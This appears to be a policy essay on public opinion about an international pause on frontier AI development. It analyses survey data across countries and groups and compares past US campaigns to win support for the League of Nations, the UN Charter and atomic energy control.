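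The desire to lead also looks weaker on a scale that separates people who care a lot from those who care a little. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43 per cent thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, while 22 per cent thought it was not too important or not important at all. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

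### Support after hearing both sides

Most polls record what people think before they have heard any arguments. A research group at the University of Maryland tries to correct for this, and its survey on autonomous weapons comes closest to testing public support for an international AI treaty.

The Program for Public Consultation surveyed people with a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes. Respondents read a briefing, then arguments for and against each proposal, before giving their verdict. Experts from both sides checked that the briefings were fair and the arguments were the strongest available. One proposal was for the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control, and an international agency to enforce the ban.

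In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74 per cent of respondents backed the treaty after considering arguments for and against it. Between 74 and 81 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing, and between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against convincing. One argument against was that limits on America and its allies could give enemies an advantage.

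This is encouraging for anyone planning a campaign, because three-quarters of voters still supported an enforced treaty after hearing the best case against it, which most of them found persuasive. But many people must have found both sides convincing, so opponents might win some of them over. In a real ratification fight, opponents would also repeat their case for months, and voters would not hear a matching reply every time.

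Support for the treaty had also fallen from 81 per cent in March 2024. The drop is probably real, given 1,202 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, although the respondents came from opt-in panels. Support for making AI programs pass a government test barely moved over the same period, from 81 to 79 per cent. The fall in support for the treaty may therefore have a separate cause, perhaps that Americans had become more worried about foreign armies, but the survey results don't show the cause.

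A ban on autonomous weapons is also easier to picture than a limit on training AI models. Most people know what a weapon is for, and few would expect the ban to deprive them of a useful product.

### Safety against other aims

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

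Each person judged nine pairs of hypothetical AI regulations, covering the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- They aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop them.
- They would apply either nationally or internationally.

Before each set, people read a short, balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. Across all countries, they chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large.

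The 12-point gap slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs, which pulls the average towards 50–50. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety about 60 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 53 per cent for the international option. A majority of 60 to 40 is solid, but much narrower than Gallup's 80 to 9.

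People also gave every type of proposal an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, even rules that technology firms would write. None of the proposals would have halted AI development. Respondents seem to support regulating AI and to be fairly relaxed about the details. That gives negotiators some freedom, but it also suggests that many respondents had not thought much about the details.

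### Support for doing it with other countries

The international part of an agreement is less popular than the safety part. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in five countries preferred international rules. But the two countries that matter most for a pause are China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference.

Other American polls also show a public that is divided or has milder views on cooperation:

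- Fox News (2026) found in May that 51 per cent of voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted to act independently.
- The AI Policy Institute found 55 per cent for international coordination and 26 per cent against, in a question about working with allies on standards.
- Gallup found that 42 per cent wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent with a few close allies and 14 per cent alone.

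Gallup and the AI Policy Institute asked about working with friendly countries. An agreement to pause frontier AI would be with China, and support for working with Canada or Japan is weak evidence that the public would support working with China.

Three RAND researchers surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 to examine which institutions Americans would trust with powerful AI (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable systems, 48 per cent of respondents answered 10 out of 10, and 78 per cent answered at least 6.

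The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked one of the named options, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those people may have considered the list and distrusted everyone on it. A bigger problem is that the question was about running an AI system, and a person who trusts a multinational partnership to do that may not trust it to inspect somebody else's system. The result is therefore only indirect evidence of public support for an international inspectorate.

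The researchers also found that each extra point a person gave to the importance of monitoring was associated with about 23 per cent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI was associated with about 14 per cent higher odds of choosing the US government. These are correlations, but they suggest that if a campaign stressed both the danger of AI and the danger of China, the first message could push people towards a multinational partnership and the second towards the US government.

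### Do people hold these views firmly?

People are much less sure who should regulate AI than whether anyone should. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same panel of American adults, in February–March and June–July. Only 1 per cent were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. But 33 per cent were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 30 per cent were unsure how AI would affect competition with China. Some of this difference may come from how prominently each question offered "not sure". In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), 13 per cent had no answer when asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI.

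Annenberg questioned the same people twice, so its data also show how much individuals change their answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's first answers perfectly predict their second, and 0 would mean that they predict nothing. The correlation was 0.64 for views on AI's effect on the United States over ten years and 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, so opinions were about as stable as reports of recent behaviour.

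The 0.64 figure suggests moderate stability. It probably overstates slightly how stable people's opinions are, because it covers 1,089 of the 1,241 people who took both surveys and seems to leave out those who were unsure at least once. Annenberg gives no such figure for the question on regulation.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, expects the fear to fade as people gain experience with AI. According to Digi24, he calls the Public First results a classic technology panic and points out that in every country but Spain, at least a third of people had rarely or never used AI.

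Annenberg's figures only partly support Chilson. Among people who never used AI, 54 per cent expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. But the two groups differed less on regulation, with 71 per cent of non-users and 63 per cent of heavy users saying the government had done too little. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so the figures can't show that using it changes minds. If Chilson is right about the effect of experience, using AI may make people more optimistic about it without much reducing their support for regulation.

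Demand for regulation has held up. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026. The share answering "too little" rose from 65 to 68 per cent between Annenberg's two surveys, which is within the margin of error.

Opinion can still move quickly when an issue affects people where they live. Between the same two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. It is harder for either side to stir up strong feelings about a limit on computing power, because people would not notice it in their daily lives as they would a data centre that may be built nearby and affect their electricity bills.

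### How much does AI matter to voters?

The weak point in public support is that voters give AI low priority. In a September poll of 1,502 American registered voters, AI came last on a list of 13 issues, according to Gold, even though it was all over the news that month. The finding is more believable because the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician known for clashing with the AI industry, who had good reason to hope AI would rank higher.

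In a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters, few of those who expected AI to cause human extinction named it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, while only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two. Only about 2 per cent did both, which is roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction and hardly more than the rate among other voters.

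Many of these people may not mean their answer about extinction very seriously, or they may mean it and feel helpless. A Minnesota truck driver who brought up the film *Terminator* told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI. Voters may also see no party to reward for acting, since few Americans think either major party has an advantage on the issue. More warnings about extinction will achieve little if people don't mean their answer seriously, but if they feel helpless, a government could make the issue matter more to them by giving them a concrete proposal to support.

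AI ranks higher as a concern when people are asked about the future. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). That put it ahead of immigration and energy security. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue. People seem to see AI as a future problem, less pressing than immediate ones such as paying the rent.

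For the moment, a legislator who opposes an AI agreement has little to fear from the average voter.

### The agreement that nobody has priced

None of these pollsters asked about a specific international agreement and its drawbacks. A realistic question would include which countries were taking part, how long the pause would last, what would end it, who could inspect data centres, and what would happen if another country cheated. It would also include an estimate of what people would lose in growth, medical advances or jobs.

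It is hard to guess how such details would change the numbers. Foreign inspectors and a visible cost would probably put some people off. But a pause that bound China equally might win over some of the Trump voters who told Public First they would not accept falling behind other countries, since it would be designed to prevent that.

The Maryland group's method would suit this problem well, because people can't give a useful opinion on inspection rights until someone has explained them. Before settling on a text, a government could commission several versions of the survey, changing the length of the pause or the number of inspections each time. The results would give it a rough estimate of its own side's win-set.

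## How do the stakes differ between populations?

If the warnings about AI are right, the main benefit of a pause would be avoiding a disaster that nobody could later prove would have happened. That makes the benefit harder to campaign on than the losses, which would come early and fall on a few groups. But people's opinions follow their material stakes only loosely, and some of the mismatches would help a government that wanted a pause.

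### Who would gain and who would pay

The table below assumes a pause that stops companies from training models stronger than today's and leaves existing models in use. Some entries are guesses, because no government has proposed detailed terms.

| Group | What a pause might give them | What it might cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in jobs AI could do | More time before stronger systems compete with them | Better tools, and new jobs in AI |
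| People near planned data centres | Fewer new sites and less pressure on electricity bills | Construction work and local tax revenue |
| Investors and staff of AI and chip firms | The same safety as everyone else | Sales, share values and some jobs |
| Patients | The same safety as everyone else | Treatments that stronger AI might have found sooner |
| Parents | Time for schools and regulators to catch up | Better teaching tools |
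| The United States and China | Less risk that a race ends in an accident or an attack | A lead, or the chance of taking one |
| Allies without frontier developers | A say in the rules, if they join | Slower access to new models |
| Poorer countries | Time to catch up | Access to chips and models, if richer countries restrict them |

How an agreement would affect each population depends on its terms. Companies need data centres to run existing models as well as to train new ones, so a pause on training might disappoint people who don't want a data centre near them. A ceiling on capability could help poorer countries, since the leaders would have to wait while others caught up. But if governments enforced the ceiling by limiting who may buy advanced chips, those same countries could be unable to get them.

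### The United States and China

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about it, and only Italians matched them, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). In South Korea, 16 per cent were more concerned than excited.

Americans are also less likely than people in any other country surveyed to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. In an Ipsos survey included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31 per cent of Americans did, compared with an average of 54 per cent across countries. An American president who campaigned for a pause could expect people to agree about the danger but doubt that the government could manage it.

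Few Americans think their country leads China in AI, which weakens the warning about losing that lead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 per cent said China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent said the United States was, while a third weren't sure. Chen (2026) reports in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* that many people in other countries also think China is ahead. Supporters of a pause could use this belief to present a pause as a way to stop a rival that is in front, and opponents could use it to argue that a pause would freeze America in second place.

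Chinese respondents are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. Qian's *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* cites the Stanford report, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45 per cent of Americans. In a University College London survey, under 10 per cent of people in China worried that AI would mean fewer jobs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026). The state has encouraged this optimism. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) promoted a survey in which 69 per cent saw more benefits than risks. When American technology executives called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry replied that it saw no reason to pause, the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported.

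People in a one-party state may hesitate to tell a pollster that a national priority frightens them. Online surveys can also over-represent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. Stanford HAI gives this warning about a survey of workers in 47 countries, although the differences between countries in that survey remained after controlling for age and education. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed people in 37 countries this spring, but not in China.

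Qian doubts that the cheerfulness is simple enthusiasm. More than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and in Qian's account people learned to adapt to upheaval because they had no choice. According to the original essay in Asterisk, those who call for a pause on AI assume people can still steer the change, an option those workers never had. If Qian is right, a Chinese campaign for a pause would first have to convince people that stopping is possible.

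People who are optimistic about AI can still support regulating it. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and Chinese respondents wanted government rather than companies to write the rules. But China was the only country without a statistically clear preference for safety over innovation. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities, most thought AI would not develop safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while about a quarter thought it would be safe regardless. Those students are not typical of the Chinese public, but some will presumably become officials.

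If Beijing decided on a pause, it could draw on high declared trust in government. In a survey by the consultancy Edelman, 86 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39 per cent of Americans, according to the Bulgarian article *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, which relays a CNN report. The same doubts about candour apply to the Chinese figure.

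### Allies and poorer countries

Most US allies have no large frontier AI developer, so they share the risks of AI but earn less of the profit. One would expect their citizens to support international limits, and Germans and Britons fit this pattern. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preferences for safety in Britain, Germany and the United States.

In a survey by Ipsos and Google, 70 per cent of South Koreans chose advancing science and medicine through AI over protecting industries through regulation, compared with 58 per cent of people globally. South Korea and Taiwan also have large chip industries that would lose orders in a pause.

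In poorer countries, opponents can say that rich countries built the technology and now want to stop others from doing the same. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026), a review of regional attitudes, links African worries about technological dependency and unequal access to colonial history. In Latin America it finds more concern about surveillance and the use of AI to suppress dissent. These claims generalize about whole continents, but they suggest that one message won't suit both. For example, a pause on training new models wouldn't stop a government that already spies on people with existing ones.

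Poll results within these regions vary a lot. On the Ipsos and Google question, 71 per cent of Nigerians chose science, more than in any other country, against 47 per cent of South Africans and 46 per cent of Indians. Google has an interest in the answer, and "protecting industries" is an unattractive description of regulation, so the results don't contradict the preference for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg found. Brazilians in their experiment wanted international rules but slightly preferred technology firms to governments to write them. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look for alternatives where the state seems poorly equipped to govern complex technology.

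Indian opinion may be shifting. The share of Indians who said AI makes them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country Ipsos surveyed. But their opinions may rest on little knowledge of AI. Only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard "a lot" about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, compared with roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France, according to Futurism. Online polls can overstate familiarity with AI. In the survey of workers, over 80 per cent of respondents in India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, but the Nigerian sample was disproportionately urban and educated. Data on whole populations show more AI use in richer countries.

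Poorer countries would also care who was promising to share the benefits of AI. In Pew's 25-country survey, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. Pew's larger 2026 survey found that people in some places, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, trust China more than the other two, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The promise might therefore need several guarantors.

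China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), reported that 82.6 per cent of respondents to its online poll wanted more developing countries to help write AI rules. A state broadcaster's online poll is weak evidence of world opinion, but it shows that China wants to argue for giving developing countries more say.

### Americans by party, age and use of AI

The two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center best show how American groups differ. Each cell below shows the percentage in February–March 2026, then in June–July.

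| Group | Government has done too little to regulate AI | AI's effect on the US will be negative | Oppose new data centres in their area |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65 → 68 | 42 → 39 | 49 → 61 |
| Democrats | 77 → 80 | 45 → 41 | 57 → 69 |
| Independents | 61 → 61 | 42 → 46 | 51 → 53 |
| Republicans | 53 → 58 | 38 → 36 | 39 → 54 |
| Aged 18–29 | 70 → 74 | 53 → 47 | 58 → 70 |
| Aged 30–49 | 57 → 64 | 47 → 42 | 52 → 60 |
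| Aged 50–64 | 65 → 67 | 36 → 40 | 45 → 58 |
| Aged 65 and over | 73 → 70 | 32 → 30 | 41 → 57 |
| Non-users | 67 → 71 | 46 → 54 | 53 → 64 |
| Light users | 70 → 70 | 47 → 40 | 48 → 60 |
| Heavy users | 60 → 63 | 34 → 29 | 48 → 60 |

Most of the changes in the first two columns could be due to chance, especially in small groups such as the 157 independents. The rise in opposition to data centres is too large to be chance, and it was steepest among Republicans and people over 65. A Republican senator might have ignored the issue in March, but a majority of Republicans now oppose building data centres nearby. However, few of these people live next to a planned site, and opposing a local data centre is very different from supporting a treaty.

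Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation, but the gap between them is 22 points. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) calls the issue less polarised than others, because it had the smallest partisan gap of the eight issues surveyed when respondents were asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled each better than Trump. That gap was still large, at 65 points, with 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans favouring Harris on AI regulation. If a president championed a pause, many voters in the other party might turn against it.

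The argument about China appeals most to Republicans and older people. Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, as did 56 per cent of over-65s and 26 per cent of under-30s. Even so, in the AP-NORC poll, 54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

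The relative optimism of heavy users doesn't extend to jobs. In the summer survey, 57 per cent of heavy users and 58 per cent of non-users expected a negative effect on employment. The growing pessimism among non-users in the table may partly come from people who tried AI and gave it up. Annenberg sorted people by their use in the past month, so former users counted as non-users, and the number of non-users rose from 195 to 253.

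### Workers, patients, parents and investors

The risk of losing work to AI gives workers an obvious reason to want a pause. In Annenberg's spring survey, 41 per cent of employed Americans worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI, including 50 per cent of employed Democrats and 32 per cent of employed Republicans. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), six in ten Britons expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and half expect an impact worse than a normal recession.

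Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between people's occupation and their support for regulating AI. They suggest that worry about jobs has spread well beyond the workers most at risk. A campaign about jobs could therefore reach a wide audience, but it may not find one group of workers who would push for a pause the way steelworkers might push for a tariff.

Opinion divides more clearly by sex. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026), drawing on the King's College study, reports that 30 per cent of British men and 18 per cent of British women think AI is positive for humanity. American women also care less than men about leading the AI race, with 36 per cent calling it extremely or very important, compared with 50 per cent of men.

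Medicine is the best domestic argument for opponents of a pause. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm. Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful, at 57 per cent. People over 50, who are more likely to need treatment, were more hopeful (63 per cent) than people under 30 (43 per cent). Annenberg did not ask patients separately.

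The survey also didn't report parents' answers separately, but 61 per cent of all adults expected AI to make children less safe online. Children would keep the chatbots they already have during a pause, so a government that gave in to the temptation to sell a pause as child protection would be promising something it couldn't deliver.

We can learn very little from polls about the investors and employees of AI firms. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A binding pause would remove their fear of being overtaken by rivals, but it would not replace the lost revenue. People whose pension funds hold technology shares would also lose a little, and may not realise it until opponents of a pause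 tell them.

### Why fear can favour a race

People who fear AI don't necessarily want their own country to hold back. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States in January 2026. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also asked about AI's benefits and risks, including job losses, loss of control and threats to humanity's existence.

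Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. On seven-point scales, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, after they accounted for people's other views. The link is weak, since moving from the bottom of the risk scale to the top would add about 0.6 points of support, compared with 2.7 for the benefits scale. But it held even for the fully autonomous lethal system, which was the least popular use in every country.

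One possible reason is that people expect other armies to have the technology anyway, so the more dangerous it is, the worse it is to be without it. Another is that people who think AI is powerful give high scores for both its risks and its uses. Jungherr and colleagues can't tell these apart, because they surveyed people only once. A third possibility is that some people give high scores to everything. That would also fit the study's other surprising result, that people with more confidence in the international order were keener on military AI.

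The evidence that fear of rivals explains the link is mixed. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support for military AI in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, but distrust of China was not clearly associated with support in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States.

Fear can also increase demand for restraint. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, and the preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for the workplace or policing. A person could want a treaty on military AI and also want their own army to have the best systems until that treaty exists.

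A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose an American voter puts the harm from an unrestrained race at 6 and the harm from stopping while China carries on at 10, and sees no harm if both stop. She should prefer a pause if she thinks the chance that China will comply is above 40 per cent. A campaign could then change her mind in several ways:

- If it convinces her that AI is twice as dangerous all round, both harms double and the threshold stays at 40 per cent.
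- If it mainly convinces her that AI is a terrible weapon in a rival's hands, the 10 might become 20, and the threshold rises to 70 per cent.
- If it convinces her that the race itself is more dangerous, the 6 might become 9, and the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

Burnham's use of the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions risks the second effect, because it presents AI as an attacker's weapon. The AI Security Institute's warning about losing control is closer to the third. Evidence that inspectors could catch cheating would help build support for an agreement whatever the voter fears most, because she would think China more likely to comply.

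### Which promises answer which objections

A government could try to address the main objections by promising to exempt medicine, share the benefits with poorer countries, and compensate people who lose income. No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of these promises raises support for a pause, so the evidence is indirect.

An exemption for medicine would cover the one area where most Americans expect AI to do good. It would be easy to write for narrow tools, such as software that reads scans, but frontier models are general-purpose. A company that trained a stronger model to find drugs would also have a model that was better at writing malware. Promising extra money for medical research with existing models might be safer, but it would not please people who think only stronger models will find the cures.

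Sharing the benefits of AI addresses poorer countries' fear that an agreement would shut them out. It could mean guaranteed access to chips and to models below the agreed limit, and seats on the body that runs the inspections. Some voters in rich countries already see the problem. Pew found that 51 per cent of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries and only 7 per cent expect AI to narrow it, but did not ask whether they would pay to close it.

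The evidence on compensation is a little better. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Most workers said they would leave their job if they were guaranteed an income equal to their current salary. A fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 per cent of their salary, and that share was similar for low and high earners. A third valued their job mainly for its own sake.

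These findings weaken a common argument against a pause, that governments can let AI develop quickly and support the workers it replaces. Money would satisfy most of these workers, if they meant what they told the survey, but a sizeable minority would still feel a loss. The same would be true of AI researchers whose work a pause stopped. Investors would be easier to compensate, since they mainly want money. But paying them would be hard to defend in Britain, where the public already expects investors and large companies to gain most from AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies*.

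## What did US governments do to win support for security agreements from 1919 to 1963?

No government has yet had to get a binding AI agreement through its own legislature, so the best evidence about such campaigns comes from older security agreements. US governments made four large efforts to win support for such agreements between 1919 and 1963. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles but approved the United Nations Charter and the Limited Test Ban Treaty by wide margins. A plan for international control of atomic energy never reached the Senate because the Soviet Union would not accept it.

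### Wilson's tour for the League of Nations

Woodrow Wilson wanted the Senate to approve the Treaty of Versailles exactly as he had signed it. The treaty created the League of Nations, whose members would guarantee one another's independence and territory. Republicans had won control of Congress days before the armistice, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*, so Wilson needed many of their votes. But he took no leading Republican to the Paris peace talks, as the University of Groningen's *Isolationism Follows Peace* notes. He also had not consulted Henry Cabot Lodge, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office.

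Lodge and his allies wanted to attach reservations to the treaty. Under the most important one, the United States would have no duty to defend other League members unless Congress specifically accepted one, according to President Profiles' *The treaty fight in the united states 1919 1920*. Another sixteen senators, the "irreconcilables", opposed the League on any terms, according to a Macmillan textbook.

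Wilson appealed directly to the public, hoping that his listeners would press their senators to ratify the Treaty of Versailles. He left Washington by train on 3 September 1919 and gave 32 major speeches on a journey of 8,000 miles. Some audiences wept. On 25 September he collapsed in Colorado, and a week later a stroke partly paralysed him. Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty* recounts that he told Democratic senators from his bed to reject every reservation, and that enough of them obeyed to defeat the version with Lodge's reservations. The treaty failed in November and again in March 1920, when it fell seven votes short.

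Nobody took scientific polls in 1919, so we don't know whether Wilson's tour changed any minds. Even if it did, there are good reasons why it didn't change senators' votes. Two-thirds of senators would not face voters until 1922 or later. More importantly, the Senate was mostly arguing over the terms of joining the League, and a voter won over by a speech had no obvious reason to be angry with a senator who would join with reservations.

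There were probably enough votes for a compromise, as Putnam's estimate suggests. Even if all 16 irreconcilables had opposed it, the other 80 senators could have supplied the 64 votes needed in a full Senate. Wilson might eventually have given way if he had stayed healthy, but I doubt his illness mattered much. According to another Macmillan textbook, he had told the French ambassador that he would "consent to nothing" and that "the Senate must take its medicine".

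Most Americans did not come to support the League afterwards. When Gallup (1941) asked in *Join League?* whether the United States should have joined, 37 per cent said yes, 37 per cent said no and the rest had no opinion.

### Selling the United Nations without seeming to

Franklin Roosevelt did not want his plan for a world organisation to fail as Wilson's had. In October 1944 his administration published the Dumbarton Oaks Proposals, a draft of what became the UN Charter. Officials then spent seven months promoting it before the final conference opened in San Francisco in April 1945. *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations*, by Haynes and Ignatieff, is the fullest account of the campaign.

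John Dickey, the State Department's public affairs chief, wrote in a confidential memo that once a finished treaty reached the Senate, the department should try to reduce the debate to a single question: "Are you for or against this treaty now?" The department therefore had to win public support while the details were still open. Campaigning this early can weaken a government's bargaining position, as the inspections example showed, but Roosevelt ran less risk because other countries badly wanted the United States to join.

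The department used almost every medium available:

- Its officials took on about 500 speaking engagements from October to April, compared with 57 speeches in the first half of 1944.
- It distributed almost 2.2 million publications, including a chart of the proposed organisation and answers to common questions.
- Together with the wartime information office, it sent press summaries to some 9,000 weekly newspapers.
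- Hollywood helped it make a 15-minute film, *Watchtower Over Tomorrow*, which went to more than 16,000 cinemas.
- It ran a Saturday evening radio series in which officials answered awkward questions from the "mailbag", and it estimated the audience at 10–15 million.

Private groups did much of the persuading. In October 1944 the State Department invited the leaders of about 100 organisations, including unions, churches, women's clubs and business associations, to an off-the-record planning session. These groups could adapt the argument to their own members, and working through them gave hostile newspapers fewer official statements to attack. The department later rewarded some of the groups by making them consultants to the American delegation at the San Francisco conference.

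The speakers mostly went where they could expect a polite audience. More than two-thirds of their appearances were in the Northeast and mid-Atlantic states, and almost 80 per cent were in cities of over 100,000 people. Haynes and Ignatieff found that officials favoured well-educated audiences and groups they already knew. This was a reasonable use of a small staff, but it probably gave supporters arguments more often than it changed isolationists' minds.

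The Chicago Tribune urged readers to reject the "Dumbarton Hoax", advocates of world government thought the Dumbarton Oaks plan too timid, and others disliked the power it gave to the largest countries. Senator Robert Taft accused the State Department of "nation-wide propaganda", a charge the department had tried to guard against. *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (MacLeish)* (MacLeish, 1945) set out a policy of not trying to "sell" the proposals and of telling people that the new organisation could not guarantee against all wars. Showing a film in 16,000 cinemas is hard to reconcile with not selling, but the admission about war was honest and left opponents less to expose.

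Meanwhile Roosevelt courted Congress in a way Wilson never had. His officials briefed congressional leaders privately during the drafting. In January 1945 Arthur Vandenberg, a prominent Republican isolationist, gave the plan measured support, and within two days he attended a bipartisan conference at the White House. Roosevelt then put Vandenberg on the delegation to San Francisco, along with the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee and a leader from each party on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. John Foster Dulles, a Republican who had criticised the plan, went as an adviser and praised it when he returned. The Senate approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2.

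### How much did the UN campaign change?

By the time the conference opened, 81 per cent of Americans in the State Department's polling wanted to join a world organisation "with police power to maintain world peace". Of those, 83 per cent (about two-thirds of the public) thought joining was very important.

The polls don't establish Haynes and Ignatieff's claim that the campaign had "a profound effect on public opinion". A wartime NORC survey found that more than seven in ten Americans would approve of joining a post-war union of nations. If NORC asked before October 1944, the campaign is unlikely to have added more than about ten points, and the two polls asked different questions. The large shift since Gallup's even split in 1941 probably had other causes, above all Pearl Harbor and the war.

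The campaign also left many people poorly informed. Only about 60 per cent of the public had heard or read of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals by April 1945, despite the campaign's use of pamphlets, radio and cinema. When members of the League of Women Voters asked people in Chattanooga what they thought of Dumbarton Oaks, one stenographer replied, "I don't eat anything but shredded wheat", according to Time.

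The campaign may have done more to stop opposition from growing than to win support. In July 1945 nearly two-thirds of Americans approved of Senate ratification of the UN Charter and only 3 per cent were against, according to Seton Hall University's *The Context for UNA-USA Programs and Activities*. About a third had no opinion, and opponents could not easily win them over because so few respected figures in either party opposed ratification.

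### The plan to control the atom

A year later the United States tried to put a dangerous new technology under international control, which makes this the closest of the four cases to an AI agreement. In March 1946 the State Department published a report by Under-Secretary Dean Acheson's committee and a panel of experts led by the public administrator David Lilienthal. They proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants everywhere. This would make inspection easier, because any country running such a plant by itself would be breaking the rules.

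Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb did much of the public education. They lectured, lobbied Congress and published *One World or None*, a collection of essays warning that there was no reliable defence against atomic weapons and that other countries would soon build them. The magazine editor Norman Cousins had gone further in a 1945 editorial, arguing that only a world government could secure human survival.

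President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons and the destruction of existing bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. At the end of the year, a UN commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

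Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, examined 35 national and four state surveys on the subject. At first, 70 to 79 per cent of Americans supported negotiations. Graham argues that this support, together with British diplomatic pressure, pushed a reluctant administration into talks in 1946 that powerful officials opposed. The talks did not produce an agreement.

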